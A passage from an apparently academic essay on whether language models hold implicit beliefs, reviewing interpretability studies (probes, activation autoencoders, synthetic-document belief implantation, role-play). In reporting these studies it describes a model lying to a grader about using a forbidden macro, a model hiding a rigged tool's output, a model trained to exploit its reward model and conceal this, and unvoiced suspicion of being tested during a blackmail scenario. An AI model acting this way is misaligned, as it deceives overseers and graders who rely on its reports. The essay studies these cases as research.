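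In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) report the most complete test against the four criteria. They trained probes on the activations as a whole and on single attention heads, the components that move information from earlier tokens to later ones. Large models did well on accuracy, and steering along the probes' directions reliably changed their behaviour, as the use criterion requires. The models also did well on uniformity, because probes trained on varied data found directions for truth that held across subjects. The results were most encouraging for single heads. Coherence was only moderate in all the models.

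Moderate coherence is not a serious problem in itself, since people's beliefs aren't perfectly coherent either. It is more of a problem for the claim that a model believes *p* while denying it. If the reading for *p* changes when *p* is reworded, the state's content may be something that merely tends to accompany *p*. The result on uniformity may also not reflect a single signal for truth. A model could have one signal for truth about cities and another for truth about numbers, and a probe trained on both could add them together.

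All of these probes test for beliefs about the world, but a similar experiment could look for a belief about method. Researchers could give Claude 3.5 Haiku the sentence "I add two numbers by combining a rough total with an exact last digit" and check whether a truth probe marks it as true, although Haiku's own explanation is that it carries the 1. If the probe did, they could shift Haiku's activations towards what the probe marks as false and ask for another sum. Intellectualists should expect this to change how Haiku adds, or at least whether it can. If Haiku still added in exactly the same way, its belief about adding would play no part in how it adds.

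### A choice between Paris and New York

In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) measured which of two competing answers was stronger inside the model, rather than looking for a general marker of truth. A typical prompt states that the capital of France is New York and then asks what the capital is. The model reasons in writing and then gives a final answer.

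To measure an answer's strength, the researchers copy an activation from the model's reasoning into a new prompt, "Sure, I'll tell you about x", in place of the "x". If the model then writes about Paris, the activation counts towards Paris. They repeat this across many tokens and layers. An answer's "Belief Dominance" is the share of activations that produce it. If half the activations produce Paris and a fifth produce New York, Paris leads by 0.3.

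The measure varied sensibly with the prompt. When Gemma 3 27B got a factual question with no false suggestion, the true answer had a typical lead of 0.45 over the false one. Mentioning the false answer in an irrelevant sentence reduced the lead to 0.34, while asserting it as fact put the false answer ahead by 0.35. The false answer was further ahead when the prompt attributed it to an encyclopedia (0.40) than to an anonymous Reddit post (0.22). In Llama 3.3 70B, by contrast, the true answer stayed ahead by 0.21 even when the prompt asserted the false one.

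The researchers then tested whether the stronger answer causes the choice. They took an activation that produced the answer the model had rejected and added it repeatedly while the model reasoned again. This shifted the gap between the two answers' final scores in the intended direction in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases, depending on the model, the task and the answer they strengthened, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Such a shift doesn't always change the model's answer.

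This is decent evidence that the states affect the choice, but it is less clear that they have the content of a belief. A state could represent New York without representing the proposition that New York is the capital of France. A model could also represent New York because it is ruling that answer out, although averaging over all the reasoning should reduce this problem. The reasoning names both cities, so the measure may partly reflect which city the model is writing about. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues leave a comparison with the written text to future work. Adding an activation that carries "New York" might also simply make those words more likely.

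Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also claim that the models can monitor these states, because after seeing some examples the models could predict their own Belief Dominance scores better than chance. Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier could do at least as well using only the names in the question. When predicting the true answer's score in Gemma, the classifier was right 57% of the time and Gemma 48%. They add that a state can affect what a model does even if the model has no special access to it. This is a serious objection to the claim about monitoring, but it doesn't weaken the claim that the states guide the choice, and an implicit belief doesn't require monitoring.

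### Turning activations into text

Probes and Belief Dominance can detect only what researchers think to look for. A natural language autoencoder describes an activation in ordinary words without researchers having to specify what to look for. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built autoencoders for three of Anthropic's Claude models, each using copies of the model it was meant to explain.

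1. The researchers run the original model on some text and copy its activation *h* for one token, usually from a layer about two-thirds of the way through.
2. A second copy of the model, the verbalizer, receives *h* in place of a word in its prompt and writes a few short paragraphs describing it.
3. A third copy, the reconstructor, sees only this description and produces an activation *ĥ*.
4. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions from which the reconstructor can get close to *h*, and adjusts the reconstructor to get closer.

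The quantity that training reduces, the reconstruction loss, is the average squared distance between the original and the reconstruction:

*L* = average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

To make this easier to interpret, the researchers compare it with the loss from always guessing the average activation *h̄*:

variance explained = 1 − *L* / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

A reconstructor that ignored the description and guessed the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The finished autoencoders score between 0.6 and 0.8, so their descriptions preserve most of the activation's variance but lose 20–40% of it.

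This process does not directly reward descriptions for being true, or even readable, so the two copies could have learned a private code. To prevent this, the researchers first trained them on summaries written by another Claude model, which alone brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4, and then penalised the verbalizer for drifting too far from ordinary text. They also tested for a code by paraphrasing the finished descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the words' meaning.

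The reconstructor also makes it possible to steer by editing text. The researchers change a description, turn both versions into activations, and add a scaled version of the difference to the original model:

Δ = *R*(edited text) − *R*(original text)

*h* → *h* + α‖*h*‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

where *R* is the reconstructor and α sets the strength. They first tried this on the couplet that Lindsey and colleagues had used, in which the model plans to rhyme with "rabbit". They replaced the rabbit with a mouse throughout the description, changing "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". At a high enough strength, Claude Opus 4.6 stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and most often chose "mouse" or "house", though only about half of the attempts succeeded. The edited text contained the word "mouse", however, so the edit may have promoted the word without changing any plan.

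### An odd number and a reward for even ones

A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number between 0 and 100, and it always gave one. They then added a line of code defining a reward for even numbers to the system prompt, the instructions that come before the user's message. With that line added, Opus almost always answered with an even number, such as 42, and never mentioned the reward.

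The descriptions of Opus's activations did include the reward for even numbers. They also included the possibility that this was a test, and they left both odd and even answers open. The researchers picked the token at the end of the line of code, where the information about the reward was especially strong, and changed "reward" to "penalty" in its description. They then steered that token with the difference between the two versions, averaged over five descriptions. This made Opus much more likely to give an odd number, and the effect was larger than when they steered with a random direction. Opus still always answered with a number, so the steering hadn't just made its output incoherent.

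Nothing in the edit was about answering with an odd number. It changed what the description said about the situation, and the answer changed as we would expect if Opus was relying on that description. This is better evidence of a belief-like state than the mouse example, because the state affects the answer through what Opus stands to gain or lose. However, a "penalty" might make a model more obedient in general, in which case Opus would do what the user asked whatever the penalty was for. One could test this by editing the description to say that *odd* numbers incur a penalty. Opus should also produce more odd numbers after this edit if the penalty makes it more obedient, but fewer if it is responding to the content.

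The result is also fragile. How often Opus chose even numbers depended on small details of the prompt, such as the size of the reward, and the effect does not seem to appear in the version of Opus that Anthropic offers to outside programmers. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* argues that internal methods in general are too fragile to settle what models believe. But here the behaviour itself is partly what is fragile, so it is a poor example of a stable belief whatever method is used to study it.

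Even if we take the result at face value, it is far from parallel to the batter's case. The prompt contained the information about the reward, so Opus unsurprisingly represented it, and an interpreter could have guessed from the even answers alone that Opus was taking it into account. Opus also never denied that the reward had affected its answer. Nobody asked, and it might have said yes if they had. An intellectualist would need a state whose content Opus rejects, but Opus only left this content out of a one-number reply.

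One example from the same research does include something like a denial. Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, had to complete a programming task without using macros, which are shortcuts that stand for longer pieces of code. It used one anyway and wrote at the top of its program that it had not. According to descriptions of its activations, this line was a way to mislead someone who would grade the work. If those descriptions are right, Mythos Preview believed it had used a macro and lied about it, whereas the batter is sincere.

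### Suspecting a test without saying so

In their largest study of an unspoken belief, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined whether Opus thinks it is being tested. In one safety test, Opus learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. In one run, Opus chose not to blackmail him and never mentioned a test in its reasoning, but the description of one activation included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

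To measure this more widely, the researchers took 50 random tokens from each of Opus's responses and had another model check whether any of the tokens' descriptions referred to a test. They could not compare the results with what Opus believed, so they varied things that should affect its suspicion that it was being tested and checked whether the measure changed as expected.

They first compared tests with real use. The measure exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 tests, and in 7 of those 10 Opus never voiced suspicion. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the descriptions showed signs of suspicion in 16% of runs in which Opus could have taken destructive actions while programming, and on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular test of programming ability, but in less than 1% of ordinary conversations with users. Among 50 real programming sessions inside Anthropic,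 the measure flagged two, and both were about designing tests.

Next, they steered Opus with a direction they got by comparing a prompt that says the model is being tested with a similar one that doesn't. Steering towards suspicion raised the measure on all six tests they tried, and steering away lowered it. Finally, they rewrote the prompts of eleven tests to sound more realistic. For example, they turned a formal four-option chemistry question into a message from someone who had just run an experiment and wanted help with the results. The measure fell or stayed the same on all eleven tests, though several differences were small enough to be due to chance.

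Together these results make it likely that the descriptions pick up something to do with tests, but it is less certain that this is a belief. Some of the flagged descriptions contain only the observation that a problem matches the format of a well-known test. A student can recognise the style of an exam question in a textbook without thinking that she is sitting an exam. The realistic rewrites removed both the style and any reason for suspicion, so they don't separate recognition from belief. The steering reached every layer, including the one that the verbalizer reads, so the descriptions may partly reflect the added direction.

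Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also warn against treating the percentages as degrees of belief. On the blackmail test, the measure was lower than the rate at which Opus openly said it suspected a test. The 50 tokens came from responses thousands of tokens long and often missed the relevant passage. Even tokens next to an open statement of suspicion had descriptions that didn't mention it.

The three comparisons test whether the measure follows suspicion, but they give little evidence about whether suspicion kept Opus from blackmailing the engineer. Opus was again silent. The researchers considered asking it afterwards whether it had been in a test, but the question might have prompted a new belief, as asking the men in Hess's study about pupils might have.

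### A calculation that overrides a tool

The best-supported description concerns arithmetic. A user asked Opus to calculate a sum, whose answer is 491, using a tool that runs code. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus reported 491 and did not mention that the tool had returned a different answer.

According to the descriptions, Opus had worked out 491 before using the tool, and went back to that answer when it replied. An attribution graph, which doesn't depend on the autoencoder, supported this. Features for a number ending in 91 were active while Opus read the problem, and they influenced its answer more than a feature for the tool's 92 did. The descriptions referred to deception only at the token where Opus gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore think that Opus registered the mismatch as it replied and had not planned to deceive anyone.

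So a state with the content 491 caused the answer 491. Opus openly expressed that belief, and it was correct. But Opus concealed where the number came from and left a false impression of its method, since a user who had asked for the tool would naturally assume that the tool supplied the number. Haiku's account of addition was similarly misleading, except that Haiku described a false method outright.

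The autoencoder's descriptions can also help researchers find a cause that they can check. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case it replied in Russian, and the descriptions had referred to Russian long before the reply began, even before the message mentioned vodka. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" did not stop it. The researchers then found faulty training data in which someone had translated the user's message into English but left the answer in the original language. Opus may have believed that the user was a Russian speaker, or the data may have trained it to treat certain English messages as cues for Russian.

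The researchers also tried the method on a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that they had trained to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide this. An AI investigator had to find the cause of the model's odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. According to Anthropic, without seeing the training data, the investigator succeeded 12–15% of the time with the autoencoder and less than 3% of the time with other interpretability tools.

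### Invented details

The verbalizer's descriptions are often wrong. One description of the rabbit couplet quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the prompt. Another, of a text about Korean historical records, named a source that the text didn't mention. Such errors remained about equally common throughout training.

Claims in the descriptions about the general theme of a text are more often true than claims about names or quotations, and a claim that recurs across neighbouring tokens is more likely to be true than one that appears once. Deleting a true claim from a description tends to harm the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference is too unreliable for checking individual claims.

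All of these checks compare descriptions with the text in front of the model, but researchers can't check a claim about what the model suspects or intends this way. The verbalizer is a language model, and it was first trained on summaries by a Claude model that had to imagine what another model would be "thinking about" at that point. The verbalizer may therefore infer what a model in that situation would plausibly think, much as Haiku plausibly describes how a person would add. Unlike Haiku's explanation, the verbalizer's description has to help rebuild the activation, which gives it at least a loose connection to the model's actual state.

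A more basic limit for the question of know-how is that a description covers only what an activation contains at one point. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that it can't reveal the algorithm the model is running. We might learn from it that Haiku is representing a number near 92, but we still need an attribution graph to see that Haiku combines a rough total with a last digit. Even if a description did mention the method, researchers would have to edit the description and check whether Haiku's addition changed before saying that a belief about the method was guiding the addition.

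### A right answer that no single state contains

A model can reliably give a correct answer without any state inside it having represented that answer first. Imagine a model that has to complete "Coastal Area Transport (" with the acronym CAT, which is a single token. Its final step scores every possible next token by adding up contributions from different parts of the activation. Suppose one part adds 4 to every token starting with C, another adds 4 to three-letter tokens with A in the middle, and a third adds 4 to tokens ending in T. CAT gets all three contributions and so scores highest, although no single part represents the whole acronym.

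CAT gets a score of 12, while CAB, CAR, COT, CUT, BAT and HAT each get 8. A token's probability is proportional to *e* raised to the power of its score, so CAT is *e*⁴, or about 55, times as likely as each of those six words. If no other tokens come close, the model answers CAT about 90% of the time. Yet no part of the model represents CAT. Each part represents only one letter, and the right answer appears only when the scores are added.

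A linear probe could still read "CAT" from this model's activations, because the probe could add the parts together itself. Steering in all three directions at once would make CAT more likely in other prompts. Both results would seem to show that a single state represents the acronym, but disabling the parts separately would show that each one handles a different letter. Without the part for the middle letter, CAT, COT and CUT would all score 8, so the model would choose each about a third of the time and still get the first and last letters right.

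Haiku made a similar mistake when it answered 98 after researchers disrupted its last-digit path. In the imagined model, each part has its own content and a clear effect on the answer. But nothing in the model has the content that the acronym is CAT until the model answers, so a belief with that content can't have caused the answer.

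## Does that state take part in other inferences and change with evidence?

A state can cause behaviour without being a belief. The visual states that Stich called subdoxastic are an example. So if researchers find a state that guides a model's answers, they still have to check whether the model also uses it to reach conclusions in quite different tasks, and whether evidence against it changes both the state and the behaviour.

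Both checks are hard to run on a belief that a model picked up in ordinary training, because nobody knows what else the model learned with it. Researchers therefore often give a model a false belief on purpose. If the altered model then reaches conclusions that depend on the false belief and the original doesn't, the added belief is the likely cause.

### Conclusions several steps away

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to make Llama 3.3 70B believe 24 false claims, usually one at a time. Some were about recent events and quite plausible. Others were technical, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. A few were blatantly wrong, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, so that doubling the distance between two bodies would cut the force to an eighth instead of a quarter.

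The simplest of their three methods was to put a persuasive account of the claim in the system prompt. The second was to edit the model's weights, with a newer method of the kind that made a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. For the third, another language model wrote 40,000 documents that took the claim for granted, such as news articles and textbook passages. The researchers then trained Llama on these documents mixed with ordinary web pages.

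One of the claims was that cakes bake at 450°F rather than the usual 350°F. The researchers asked the altered model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. The false temperature can affect the last answer only through several steps, for example by inferring that hotter ovens wear out sooner and so cost more to maintain.

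Models trained on documents generally drew such conclusions, though less reliably from the most blatant falsehoods. They also gave the false answer in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although all the documents were in English. Prompted models did about as well as trained ones on the distant tasks. Edited models did badly, often picking up one consequence of a claim without the rest.

An edit can therefore change a structure that several answers share, as tacit knowledge in Davies's sense requires, and still not give the model a premise it can use in other reasoning. The comparison with the other methods is a little unfair to editing, because Slocum and colleagues had to split each story into single-sentence facts to suit the method.

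They also varied how diverse the documents were while keeping the number fixed. A model trained on paraphrases of one description answered direct questions about the claim as well as a model trained on varied documents, but did much worse on the distant tasks. Two models can therefore affirm the same claim and differ greatly in what they infer from it. This supports Stich's decision to treat report and inference as separate marks of belief.

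The varied documents therefore gave Llama something very like a belief, by the test of inference. It was not implicit, because Llama would state the claim when asked. The experiment supports the first view by showing that a language model can have states that take part in inferences as widely as a belief does, but it doesn't show that a state the model disavows does so.

### Believing a claim and playing along with it

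A model might draw conclusions from a claim while only pretending to believe it. To test whether their document-trained models were doing this, Slocum and colleagues told an unaltered model to pretend that a false claim was true. It answered ordinary questions as a believer would, but often gave up the claim when told to scrutinise its own reasoning or when a wrong answer would cause real harm. In those cases, the document-trained models kept to the claim much more often, except when it was among the most or least plausible.

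Whether a model comes to believe a false claim depends partly on what the training text tells it to do. When Slocum and colleagues labelled every document as synthetic and intended to make models believe something false, the model still came to believe all but the most blatantly false claims. But when they trained it on conversations that began with an instruction to pretend, it no longer asserted the claims once they removed the instruction. They suspect that this training changed how the model plays a part but not what it says in its own voice.

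The effect of the notices resembles the Spinozan theory's prediction that people keep using information they know to be false. But it is weak support for extending the theory to models, because training rewards a model for predicting the rest of the document, and a warning at the top does not change the text that follows.

Slocum and colleagues also checked whether the model represented the new claims the same way it represents ordinary facts. A standard truth probe marked most of them as true, both in prompted models and in models trained on documents, so a "true" reading doesn't guarantee that the model will maintain a claim when challenged. They then trained a stricter probe on a smaller model, with implanted truths and falsehoods among its examples. This probe identified most of the implanted falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones. It may have identified the others from some quirk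 of the synthetic documents, which contain unusually many words expressing surprise, so the model doesn't necessarily disbelieve a claim that the probe can distinguish from an ordinary fact.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, studied models playing 15 historical characters. A model playing Charles Darwin will say that light travels through the "luminiferous aether", as people of his time believed. The researchers scaled a truth probe so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1, then measured how far training raised the reading for such claims. They also challenged the model after it asserted a claim, with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree.", and asked it questions whose answers depended on the claim.

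They compared two kinds of character training with harmful fine-tuning, in which a model trained on bad medical advice starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B:

| Training | Rise in truth reading | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Longer training on the character's voice and worldview | 0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
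| Harmful fine-tuning | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

In the last row, the truth reading is for statements that deny or endorse historical atrocities, where the rise was largest, while the other two figures cover false statements on 13 subjects.

After the lighter character training, the model sounded like Darwin but usually withdrew his mistaken claims when challenged, often while staying in character. When challenged on claims from his time that are still true, it defended them 64.9% of the time. So the readings of its internal state mostly agreed with its reasoning, and both disagreed with its first answers. The first view would lead us to expect this if the model had a belief about the world that its role kept it from stating. But a belief that comes out after one challenge is not very hidden, and the batter would not give up his account of his swing so easily.

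The other two rows are harder to interpret. Even the rise of 0.28 is little more than a quarter of the distance between an average falsehood and an average truth, so it doesn't show that the model came to represent the claims as true. The longer character training raised the reading less than half as much, yet the model defended its claims about as often. Within the historical roles, the reading for a claim only weakly predicted whether the model would defend it, with a correlation of 0.21. The probe seems to detect something relevant to the model's commitment to a claim, but not everything that produces that commitment.

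The same doubt applies to beliefs that come from synthetic documents. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that researchers have to establish that a model holds such a belief in much the same way as they would for any other, and that the model may still be role-playing or hold the belief only in some contexts.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, deliberately made a model's beliefs depend on context. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, each document preceded by its fact in a special tag, and then put a new false fact in the tag. On simple questions, the trained model acted on the new fact without citing the prompt 86% of the time. The original model did so 9% of the time and usually mentioned where the fact came from. On rough estimates several steps removed from the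 fact, the trained model used most kinds of fact nearly as often as models trained separately on each one.

Sutradhar and Roger also looked for signs that the model privately regarded the fact as false. They used a Jacobian lens, which translates activations from the middle of a model into the words they point towards, and counted words such as "wrong" and "mistaken". These words appeared when the original model processed answers based on a false fact, but in the trained model they were no more common for those answers than for answers based on a true fact.

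This looks much more like belief than the Darwin role does, but the model gave the fact up more easily when challenged than models trained on that fact alone. The state also lasts only while the line is in the prompt. A defender of fragmented belief could say that the line makes a store of beliefs available and that removing it makes them unavailable again. It could equally be role-play so thorough that the model no longer represents the claim as false, and the experiment doesn't distinguish the two.

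### A belief inferred from reactions

In all these experiments, someone told the model the proposition or trained it to assert claims in character. But nobody told the batter that his eyes jump ahead, so he would have had to acquire his supposed hidden belief through practice. The closest parallel in a language model is in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026).

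They started from Aaron Beck's theory, the basis of cognitive behavioural therapy, that a few core beliefs people hold about themselves shape how they react to, explain and cope with events. For each of six such beliefs, including "worthless", "incapable" and their opposites, they trained ten models on about 340 short reactions to everyday events that someone with the belief might have. Hardly any of the reactions named the belief.

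The researchers then gave the models situations with six possible replies, one for each belief. The questions covered topics the training had not, such as how to cope, why an event had happened, and what the model thought of itself in general. Before training, the models chose each belief's reply 16.7% of the time on average, the rate expected by chance. After training, they chose the reply for the trained belief 31–41% of the time. So training a model to react like someone with a certain belief also made it more likely to endorse that belief.

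The effect extended to factual questions. When they had to answer, models trained on the reactions of someone who feels incapable got as many questions right as models trained on the opposite reactions. When they could choose "I don't know", the first group chose it 2.7 to 5.6 times as often as the second on questions that both could answer. The first group still had the knowledge but used it less often, as we might expect of someone who believed they were incapable.

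Wu and colleagues found a direction in the activations that produces part of the training's effect. They calculated it using only questions about immediate reactions, then added it to a model that had not had the training. The model's choices on the other questions moved towards the belief. In the best cases, this shift was 30–60% as large as the one training had produced. A single internal change can therefore affect reactions, explanations and statements about oneself, which is good evidence for the first view's claim that one state underlies all three.

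It is much less certain that the state has the content "I am incapable". The models' judgments about a person called Jordan, who never appeared in the training, changed about as much as their judgments about themselves. The models also seemed to prefer certain replies whatever the situation. When the researchers corrected for this in Llama-3.1-8B, the shift fell from over 20 percentage points to 6.1 and was no longer specific to the trained belief. The shift looks more like a general preference for certain kinds of reply than a belief about oneself, which should combine with the details of a situation.

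The study also doesn't cover skills like addition. The reactions were sentences written by a language model that had the belief in its instructions, and a reader can infer a good deal about a speaker's beliefs from a sentence such as "I knew I'd mess this up". But a reader can't tell from the answer 95 whether anyone carried a 1, so a model could learn to infer the belief behind a remark without being able to infer the method behind a sum.

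### Whether evidence changes the belief

Slocum and colleagues tested how their models respond to contrary evidence, which Wu and colleagues did not do. In one test, a second language model spent four turns pointing out contradictions between a false claim and other facts. The models trained on documents usually kept the claim and argued back, while prompted models often abandoned it. Extra time to reason made little difference. Models that started from one answer switched to the other while thinking in at most 10% of cases.

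Such stubbornness doesn't rule out belief, since people also keep beliefs that others have refuted. In a different test, the models seem to defer to whatever authoritative text they are given rather than weigh the evidence. They gave up many of their false claims when a web search tool returned a detailed account of the truth. But when the tool returned a detailed account of the *false* claim, the original model, which otherwise got the facts right, accepted it about as readily.

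Models respond to how authoritative a source looks, which is a crude sensitivity to evidence. To find out whether they weigh evidence, researchers would have to give them good and bad arguments from the same source. These tests also measured only the models' answers. If an answer changes but the internal state doesn't, the model may just be repeating the web page.

The model that learned the inverse cube law treated it as true or false depending on the type of task rather than on new evidence. It used the law to solve physics problems, and its belief affected its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. But when the researchers asked it to criticise a text that stated the law, it correctly identified the law as false.

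Of the cases here, this one comes closest to a model rejecting a proposition on which its behaviour depends. It is hard to reconcile with the second view, because a state that feeds so many calculations and distant conclusions isn't subdoxastic by Stich's test of inference. Fragmented belief explains it easily. One prompt activates what the model learned from the synthetic documents, and the other activates the physics it already knew, much as different places activated David Lewis's two maps of Princeton. The case supports attributing an implicit belief about the world to the model when it acts as a critic, although it would avow the same belief when solving a problem. Instilling that belief also took 40,000 documents that asserted the law in words.

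To study how well a belief survives alongside a model's other beliefs, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, defined its stability as

γ(*P*) = (number of statements *x* for which Pr(*P* | *x*) > *t*) / (number of statements *x*)

Here *P* is the belief, and *x* ranges over the other statements in a test set that the model doesn't disbelieve. Pr(*P* | *x*) is the probability of *P* given *x*, and *t* is the lowest probability that the model gives to anything it believes. If Pr(*P* | *x*) stays above *t* for 220 of 250 such statements, the stability of *P* is 0.88. Two beliefs can be equally strong on their own but differ in stability. For example, a model may give the same probability to Oslo being in Norway as to Paris being in France, but also treat it as plausible that Oslo is in Sweden.

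Dies and colleagues estimated these probabilities by probing the activations for sentences of the form "Given *x*, *P*". In 12 models, a belief's probability on its own explained less than half of the variation in its stability. They then paired beliefs of similar probability and had a simulated user disagree with the model three times. In 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject, the model's confidence moved more for the less stable beliefs. But most of the differences were small, and in 24 combinations the margin of error included zero.

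A belief can be stable without responding well to evidence. "Oslo is in Sweden" should make a model less sure that Oslo is in Norway, while "Surat is in India" should make no difference, but the measure counts both statements equally. Dies and colleagues point out that a false belief that resisted every objection would be very stable. Results on this measure therefore don't favour a hidden belief over a mere skill, or the reverse. Researchers would learn more by separating relevant statements from irrelevant ones, since a state that irrelevant statements can change but relevant ones can't would be a poor candidate for belief.

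### Reusing a skill and drawing an inference

Llama-3.1-8B uses the same 28 neurons to add numbers, months, weekdays and hours. This reuse isn't enough to pass the test of inference, because applying one procedure to many inputs is different from using one proposition in many arguments.

As Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* explains, Llama represents a number by its position on several circles at once. Each position corresponds to the remainder when the number is divided by the size of the circle. The number 17, for instance, is at 1 on a circle of size 2, at 2 on a circle of size 5, and at 7 on a circle of size 10. To work out which month comes six months after August, Llama adds 6 and 8 separately on each circle:

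- On the circle of size 2, the sum is at 0.
- On the circle of size 5, it is at 4.
- On the circle of size 10, it is also at 4.

These positions fit 4, 14, 24 and so on, and the larger circles narrow the answer to 14. Later layers turn 14 into February. When Feucht and colleagues changed the positions to those of another number, Llama tended to name the month for that number instead. But they had to amplify the signal to about ten times its natural strength, and Goodfire accepts that the explanation is incomplete.

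The result, 14, does lead to a further conclusion about the month, so the states involved take part in limited inference. But no inference here uses the *method* as a premise. When Llama 3.3 70B had learned the false baking temperature, it could combine that temperature with facts about safety, wear and cost. A comparable use of a belief about adding would be to infer from "I turn months into numbers and add them" that it is more likely to get questions wrong when they run past December. Llama-3.1-8B answered every question about months correctly when the sum was 12 or less, but only 55% when it was higher. Feucht and colleagues didn't test whether Llama could predict this difference.

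The researchers also asked for the same calculation in mathematical notation, such as (6 + 8) mod 12, which means the remainder after dividing 6 + 8 by 12. Llama did worse on these questions than on the ones about months, even with numbers in the same range. The second view predicts this sort of restriction, since a skill can work for one kind of question but not for another that requires the same calculation. The result isn't conclusive, because Llama may be bad at the notation, and the researchers did not work out how it gets from 14 to February.

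A model that changes its answers after seeing incorrect sums may still be adding in the same way. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) describes models that learn from examples such as 4 + 3 = 8 and 3 + 2 = 6 to give answers that are one too high. The paper treats this task as ordinary addition followed by an extra step that adds 1. If the models work this way, the examples leave the original skill in place. But a sensible reader would take the examples as the rules of a game, not as proof that 4 + 3 is 8, so it would be wrong to call this insensitivity to evidence.

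A better test would give a model evidence about its method. Researchers could train Llama on thousands of documents reporting that models of its kind add by counting up in ones, then ask it to do sums and explain how it did them. The experiments with synthetic documents suggest that its explanation would change, and that it might also predict that large sums take it longer. Intellectualists should expect a belief that guides addition to respond to such evidence, or explain why it doesn't. If the 28 neurons kept adding as before, Llama would be like Albert Pujols, who would not have hit Jennie Finch's pitches any better after hearing them described.

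## Can evidence from inside a model decide between the accounts?

An experiment can decide between two accounts only if they predict different results. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds by combining a rough total with an exact last digit, but it says that it carries the 1. On the implicit-belief account, Haiku believes that it adds by the method it actually uses, and this belief guides its adding. On the tacit-knowledge account, Haiku adds using internal structures that each serve many sums, and none of these structures is a belief. If Haiku has only bare associations, it has a separate link from each sum to its answer, like the system that stored ten separate answers about the Eiffel Tower.

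On the pattern view, whatever Haiku does is evidence of how closely it matches a believer, so the view yields no predictions of its own. Its column below gives the resulting verdict instead.

| Intervention | Implicit belief | Tacit knowledge | Bare association | Pattern view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage the last-digit path and ask for new sums | Last digits go wrong across a whole family of sums, but the rough size stays right | The same | Only sums with a damaged link go wrong | Haiku loses some skill, and little follows about belief |
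| Ask which sums its method would get wrong | It picks sums where a rough total could mislead it | It picks sums with a carry, in line with its false explanation | The same as for tacit knowledge | The right choice brings it closer to believing |
| Give it evidence that its method is unreliable | It adds differently or becomes less sure of its answers | Only what it says about adding changes | The same as for tacit knowledge | It is closer to believing if its sums or its confidence change too |
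| Train it to describe its method correctly | The true description is easier to learn than a false one, and affects more of its other answers | A false description works just as well | The same as for tacit knowledge | It comes to believe the description as its other answers fall into line |

Damaging the last-digit path can distinguish bare association from the other two accounts. Of the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, 100 have a first number ending in 6 and a second ending in 9. Disabling the feature for that pair of endings should spoil all 100, whereas cutting a separate link for 36 + 59 would spoil only one. Haiku already seems to have shared structure, since replacing this feature also changed the year it predicted for a journal citation. But if the damage doesn't affect sums of numbers ending in 6 and 8, Haiku has one structure for each pair of endings and no single rule for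 last digits. It would have tacit knowledge of each entry in the last-digit addition table, and the table as a whole would be a set of associations.

This experiment can't distinguish tacit knowledge from belief, because a belief about how to add would still need some machinery to do the adding.

To ask Haiku about its mistakes, researchers first have to know what mistakes its method would produce. Suppose, as a simplification, that it answers with the number nearest to its rough total that has the right last digit. For 36 + 59, any rough total between 90 and 100 gives 95, but a rough total of 88 gives 85. Someone who forgets to carry the 1 also gets 85, so this sum can't distinguish the two methods. There is nothing to carry in 32 + 54, but a rough total of 92 would still give 96 instead of 86. If Haiku believes that it uses rough totals, it should recognise that this sum could come out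 ten too high, whereas if it has only its school explanation to go on, it should not expect this error.

Haiku may get every two-digit sum right, in which case researchers would have to use longer numbers. They should also check, as Song and colleagues did in their study of grammar, whether a closely related model can predict Haiku's mistakes equally well.

Haiku might keep using the method after being given evidence that it is unreliable, even if Haiku has the belief, just as a person with a bad knee keeps walking on it. Haiku's confidence in its sums is a better measure. Researchers would also have to make Haiku answer immediately, because otherwise it might write out the steps and so switch to the school method.

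Training Haiku to describe its method needs a control too. Slocum and colleagues got a model to draw distant conclusions from false claims just by training it on documents. So if Haiku learned the true description and then drew conclusions from it, that alone wouldn't show that it had believed the description all along. A copy of Haiku should get the same training with an equally complicated false description. The comparison supports the implicit-belief account only if the true description has an advantage over the false one.

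Some intellectualists will say the belief is purely practical, so Haiku can use it to add and for nothing else. If so, Haiku couldn't use it to predict its mistakes, revise it after reading about the method, or draw on it to learn a description. Every prediction in the implicit-belief column would match the one for tacit knowledge, and no result could distinguish the two accounts.

### The same tests on a belief about the user

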